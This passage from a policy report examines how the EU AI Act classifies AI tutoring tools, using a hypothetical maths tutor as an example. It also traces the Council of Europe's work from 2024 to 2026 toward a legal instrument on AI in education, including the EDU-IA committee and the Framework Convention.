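Two other criticisms do not hold for the Act's final text. The study describes many AIED products as carrying out "social scoring" by default, because they compare learners' behaviour and results. The Act bans social scoring only where the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, and choosing an exercise based on a pupil's earlier answers is neither. The study also raises the concern that most schools are not public spaces and so escape restrictions that apply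 only in such spaces. In the final law, that limit applies to the ban on real-time biometric identification by the police, not to the education rules.

The study listed the scraping of children's pictures from school websites for AI-assisted abuse among the harms that data law does not properly address. The July 2026 amendment has since answered this concern with a ban on AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material. The ban, which starts on 2 December 2026, also covers systems that could foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

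A defender of the Act can reply more broadly that the high-risk rules require work before a system is sold, backed by large fines, and so go beyond redress after harm. The Commission can also amend Annex III, as Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* notes, so it could add more educational uses without waiting for a treaty. That would probably be the quickest way to bring more teaching software under binding rules. But it would not help pupils in most of the 19 Council of Europe states outside the EU, and the requirements for the new uses would still not include proof that pupils learn.

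### A maths tutor under the Act

Suppose a company sells schools a maths tutor built on another company's general language model. A 12-year-old answers ten questions on fractions. The tutor estimates how much she has understood, then either moves her on to decimals or gives her more practice.

The tutor looks high-risk under the Act's wording, because it evaluates learning outcomes and uses them to steer the learning process. The European Commission's examples make this less certain, because they mostly depend on whether the results affect a grade. A learning assistant is high-risk if teachers use its reports to help decide end-of-period grades. The learning companion for pupils with autism or dyslexia also adjusts the material to the pupil, but the Commission leaves it out because teachers do not use it for grading or assessment. If the girl's teacher uses the tutor's results for her school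 report, the tutor is clearly high-risk. If the results stay inside the program, the company could cite the companion to argue that the tutor is not high-risk. That argument would be weak, because the tutor tests her and the Act's words about steering would mean little if only grades counted. If she chose to use the tutor at home, without her school requiring it, it would probably fall outside the high-risk list.

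The Article 6(3) exemption would not help the company, because it excludes systems that profile people. The tutor does this when it assesses what an individual child can do and acts on that assessment.

The company would do better to write its terms carefully, because the classification depends on the provider's intended purpose. It could state that schools must not use the results for assessment. If a teacher used them for assessment anyway, the school might have changed the tutor's purpose, and under Article 25 anyone who turns a system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. The original company would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but it is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so the school could end up with legal duties it had no means of fulfilling.

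If the company accepts that the tutor is high-risk, it has to show that the tutor assesses pupils' understanding accurately enough for its purpose. The tutor's data must suit the pupils who will use it, so results from American adults would not be enough for 12-year-olds in Portugal. The company also has to consider risks to children, such as the tutor keeping a slow reader on easy exercises because it counts trouble with the wording as trouble with fractions. A teacher must be able to understand the tutor's recommendation and overrule it.

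The company cannot do all this alone, because it did not build the language model. The Act requires a written agreement under which the model's supplier provides the necessary information and technical access, and the 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule. Suppliers of general-purpose models cannot avoid the rule by releasing them under an open-source licence. These provisions meet much of the study's demand for clear responsibility at each layer of a product.

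The company does not have to show that the tutor improves anyone's maths. A tutor could assess every answer correctly and meet the Act's requirements even if it left pupils worse off after losing access to it, as happened with GPT-4's standard interface in Türkiye.

The preparatory study's proposals would change this. The evidence required before the tutor is used should come from a large independent trial in which pupils also take a test without it some weeks later. Someone would have to check the tutor's teaching method, for example whether it explains a mistake or only shows the answer. The company would have to disclose the tutor's educational purpose and any known unintended consequences. The proposals would also forbid the tutor to manipulate pupils, perhaps with rewards that keep them practising after they have stopped learning, whereas the Act bans manipulation only if it causes significant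 harm.

These requirements would apply to any AI-enabled technology in an educational setting, whether or not it affects grades. The company could not avoid them by telling teachers to ignore the results.

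## What governments have done with the proposal, 2024 to 2026

Havinga, Holmes and Persson finished their study in time for the Council of Europe's second working conference on AIED, held in Strasbourg on 24 and 25 October 2024. About 130 people attended in person, according to the Council of Europe's official report, *Artificial Intelligence and Education* (2025). They included experts nominated by governments and representatives of companies, which had played little part in the first conference. Holmes presented the study in a ten-minute slot on the first morning. He ended with its conclusion that current policies do not protect learners and teachers adequately and that education urgently needs its own legal instrument.

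### Arguments at the second conference

Two lawyers, Julija Kalpokienė and Malgorzata Cyndecka, made the fullest legal case. They compared the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's data protection convention, the EU AI Act and the EU's data protection regulation, and found that all four rest on similar values but none deals with the particular needs of education. They proposed an international framework that would add safeguards without repeating existing ones. Cyndecka was hardly neutral, since she had co-written the survey of member states with Holmes.

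Elodie Weil of the French data protection authority noted that the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but not of those in lower categories, and she thought this could cause problems in schools. Andrea Tognoni of 5Rights, a children's rights group, said that current law fails to address AI's effect on children's rights, and that schools also struggle to apply the privacy law they already have. A new treaty would do little to help schools apply existing law.

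Lars Sollesnes of Norway's education ministry was more reserved about the proposal. He said that municipalities and teachers in Norway make many of the decisions about AI, while the state sets general values and does not prescribe tools. He did not oppose a new legal instrument, but requiring approval for every product before schools can use it would fit poorly with that system.

One working group, moderated by Tuomi and Chounta, discussed whether new regulation was needed at all. Its members preferred supporting education to regulating it, and wanted any rules to target technology providers. They still concluded that regulation could steer innovation towards socially useful products. Another group, on the environment, wanted more public awareness before "(hard) regulations". Estelle Ciesla of Stanford University presented polls of American teachers and high-school students, taken after they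 had heard from experts. Most opposed banning AI in schools, and 88% of the teachers and 83% of the students wanted structured resources on using it responsibly, a form of guidance that does not require a law.

At the end, Havinga listed what the discussion had not yet covered, including concerns about how far a legal instrument would bind states and how it would fit with national rules. But according to the executive summary, participants "unanimously agreed" that regulation is essential. Villano Qiriazi, the head of the Education Department, spoke of a "strong consensus", which matches the record of the discussions better.

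The conference produced seven main recommendations. The most important was to develop a legal instrument for education, in line with the Framework Convention, that would cover privacy, bias and children's rights. The seven do not include the study's proposal to require proof before a product enters a classroom. The only recommendation on evidence is for large-scale research on the effects of AIED. The recommendations also do not specify whether the instrument should bind states.

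### From the expert group to EDU-IA

In March 2025 the CDEDU agreed to propose a new committee of experts on AI and education, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged report of the 7th plenary meeting* (2025). Work on the proposal for a legal instrument began in June, before the committee existed. The existing experts had drawn up a set of obligations for member states, educational institutions, municipalities and technology providers by the time of the third conference, on 8 and 9 October 2025, according to the Council of Europe's draft programme for the event. Holmes and Persson were due to explain them in ten minutes. Working groups would then look for gaps, with help from the French data protection authority and Privacy International, among others.

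The organisers planned to launch a "Compass for AI and Education" at the conference. It has four parts: regulation, a recommendation on AI literacy, a toolbox for policy makers and schools, and a framework for evaluating educational technology. The law that Holmes and his co-authors want had become part of a larger programme made up mostly of guidance.

The Committee of Ministers was due to approve the terms of reference for the new committee, EDU-IA, in November 2025. EDU-IA first met on 14 and 15 January 2026. Its 15 government-appointed members have one vote each. Other states may attend at their own expense, and the EU, UNESCO, the United States and approved civil society groups may take part without voting. This gives governments control of a proposal that independent experts had previously developed.

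Governments have given EDU-IA few resources. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee of Experts* (2025) provides for two two-day meetings a year, €57,000 a year for meetings, and half a senior and half a junior staff post. It also sets 2026 deadlines for three of the committee's four tasks.

### A proposal for a draft

One of those tasks is a "proposal for the development of a draft legal instrument" to regulate AI systems in education, due by 31 December 2026. Taken literally, the wording requires EDU-IA only to propose that someone develop a draft, and a paper on the scope and form of a future instrument would be enough. Governments would still have to negotiate and adopt the instrument itself. When the Council of Europe announced the committee's first meeting, it shortened the phrase to "proposal for a legal instrument", which makes the work sound more advanced than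 the mandate requires.

The mandate also limits the instrument's content by requiring it to apply the provisions of the Framework Convention to education. EDU-IA therefore has to start from principles that governments have already accepted for AI in general, whereas a free-standing treaty could create whatever duties they agreed on. EDU-IA also has to work on the instrument with the Council of Europe's steering committee for new digital technologies.

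The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, and states outside Europe can join it, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI*. Courthouse News reported that it was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. States that ratify it must ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets out principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, and requires remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. It applies directly to public authorities, such as a state school that uses software to select pupils, and to companies acting for them. States must also address the risks from other private companies but can choose how, so a company selling a tutoring app to parents may have no new duties.

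Havinga, Holmes and Persson rightly complain that the Convention barely mentions education. The closest provision, Article 20, requires states to promote digital literacy and skills throughout the population. It covers what people learn about AI, but not AI that teaches or grades them. Article 18 requires states to take account of children's particular needs and vulnerabilities, but it does not mention schools. According to the official report of the 2024 conference, Qiriazi said that the Convention recognises education as a special case in need of its own rules. No article does this, and Kalpokienė and Cyndecka told the same conference that the Convention lacks such rules.

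General treaties mention few sectors, so the Convention's omission of education is a weaker argument for a new law than it first appears. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the drafting, said in 2022 that each policy area should develop its own instrument afterwards.

Article 16 of the Convention also requires states to adopt measures to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, including, where appropriate, testing a system before its first use and again after significant changes. States must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. EDU-IA could apply this to education by specifying which products need testing and which uses are unsuitable for children. That would be close to the proof before use that Holmes and his co-authors demand in the study. But Article 16 covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. To require evidence that an AI maths tutor works,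 EDU-IA would have to argue that a tutor endangers pupils' right to education if it leaves them knowing less.

### Whether the instrument will bind states

EDU-IA's mandate and the published reports of the CDEDU's meetings do not show whether the text will be binding. The best evidence for a binding text is the policy brief, in which the Council of Europe describes a "legally binding instrument" as its proposed approach, but the brief is not a decision by governments.

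The recommendation on AI literacy shows that governments can apply the Framework Convention without binding themselves further. The Council of Europe says the recommendation gives "concrete effect" to Article 20. EDU-IA could propose a similar recommendation on the use of AI in schools. It could also propose a binding protocol to the Convention.

The CDEDU has sought a treaty on another subject, the automatic recognition of university qualifications. In September 2025 it approved a plan for a binding convention, approved terms of reference for a drafting committee and asked the Committee of Ministers for permission to begin, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged report of the 8th plenary meeting* (2025). The ministers had agreed by March 2026. The reports of the CDEDU's three meetings between March 2025 and March 2026 contain no similar request for AI in education.

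The response to the qualifications project also gives some idea of the resistance a treaty on AI in classrooms could meet. Seventeen countries supported the project and offered to help with the drafting. Ten others, including Germany and Spain, attached conditions or raised concerns, and those of Iceland, Norway and Sweden were "significant". An AI treaty would go further into how countries run their schools and would also affect large technology companies.

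### Where the work stands

EDU-IA may already be behind schedule. In March 2026 the CDEDU approved a revised work plan with final outputs expected in November 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged report of the 9th plenary meeting* (2026). The report does not list the new deadline for each task. The proposal for a legal instrument could still be due at the end of 2026, since the original plan already allowed until December 2027 for guidelines on education data. But EDU-IA meets for four days a year, so it was likely to struggle with three deadlines in its first twelve months.

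Mark Leiser, an associate professor at Riga Graduate School of Law, will be the project's lead legal expert and principal drafter, according to an undated announcement by the school. He is to compare existing laws and prepare a draft instrument with explanatory documents, which is more than the mandate strictly requires. The plan for explanatory documents does not show that the text will be a treaty, because the AI literacy recommendation also came with an explanatory memorandum.

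Leiser agrees with Havinga, Holmes and Persson that the law should not only respond "after something has gone wrong". The project will look at automated assessment, profiling, discrimination, data governance and over-reliance on AI, as well as the responsibilities of schools, public authorities and companies. The announcement does not mention independent proof that a product works. It stresses that schools should remain free to use beneficial technology and that governments will decide the instrument's final form and content.

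Holmes has no confirmed role in EDU-IA. The committee elected Daniela Hau, head of innovation at Luxembourg's education ministry, as chair and Vassilis Koutsoumpas of Greece as vice-chair, and the announcement of its first meeting names no other members. The programme for October 2025 lists Holmes as a "Council of Europe Expert", but that was before EDU-IA existed, and the title does not make him a government's representative. He may still advise the committee or help with drafting. The biographies that describe him as leading the expert group cannot mean EDU-IA, because Hau chairs it.

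Holmes's influence is easier to see in the recommendation on AI literacy, which the Committee of Ministers adopted in early September 2026. It contains 22 guiding principles and seven operational recommendations, on matters such as curricula and teacher training, but it does not restrict any product. It divides AI literacy into human, technological and practical dimensions and emphasises the human one, which covers dignity, privacy and autonomy. Holmes co-led the 2024 workshop on what the human dimension should include, and he was due to introduce the draft recommendation at the 2025 conference.

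Even this non-binding text took three years from request to adoption, and a convention would also need ratifications. The education ministers asked for the text in September 2023, and the CDEDU endorsed an outline in March 2025. Qiriazi had hoped to finish by the end of that year, but the planned date later moved to June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *The Steering Committee for Education (CDEDU) approves a landmark framework* (2026). The text was adopted in September 2026.

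The study's call for evidence may have a better chance of being met through the European reference framework for evaluating educational technology, which EDU-IA was originally due to complete by 31 December 2026. A feasibility study recommended a core set of criteria for all countries and further recommendations that each could adapt. About 20 people discussed the idea at the 2024 conference. They agreed that schools need robust evidence, but said that testing is too expensive to repeat often and suggested checklists or pilot projects instead.

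Nick Nicholas told the same conference that Australia's national programme evaluates products for cybersecurity, privacy and child safety but has gaps in evaluating their educational impact. A European framework with the same gaps could approve a secure AI tutor that doesn't help students learn. Even a good framework would only inform schools' choices unless a law required companies to meet its criteria.

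The education ministers met again in Podgorica, Montenegro, on 3 and 4 December 2026. The Council of Europe's *Empowering educators for a democratic Europe in the digital age* (2026) had announced a resolution on priorities for 2027 to 2030 and expected representatives from 40 countries. One theme was teachers and digital transformation, and the Council of Europe's *Teachers and digital transformation* (2026) set out a discussion centred on the teaching profession. The main documents planned for endorsement were a white paper on the teaching profession and a project on citizenship education, with no mention of the legal instrument. Portal Analitika's *Podgorica okupila obrazovne lidere Evrope* (2026) reported on 5 December that the ministers had reviewed the "Learners First" strategy and adopted priorities up to 2030. It is not yet clear whether those priorities include a law on AI in education.
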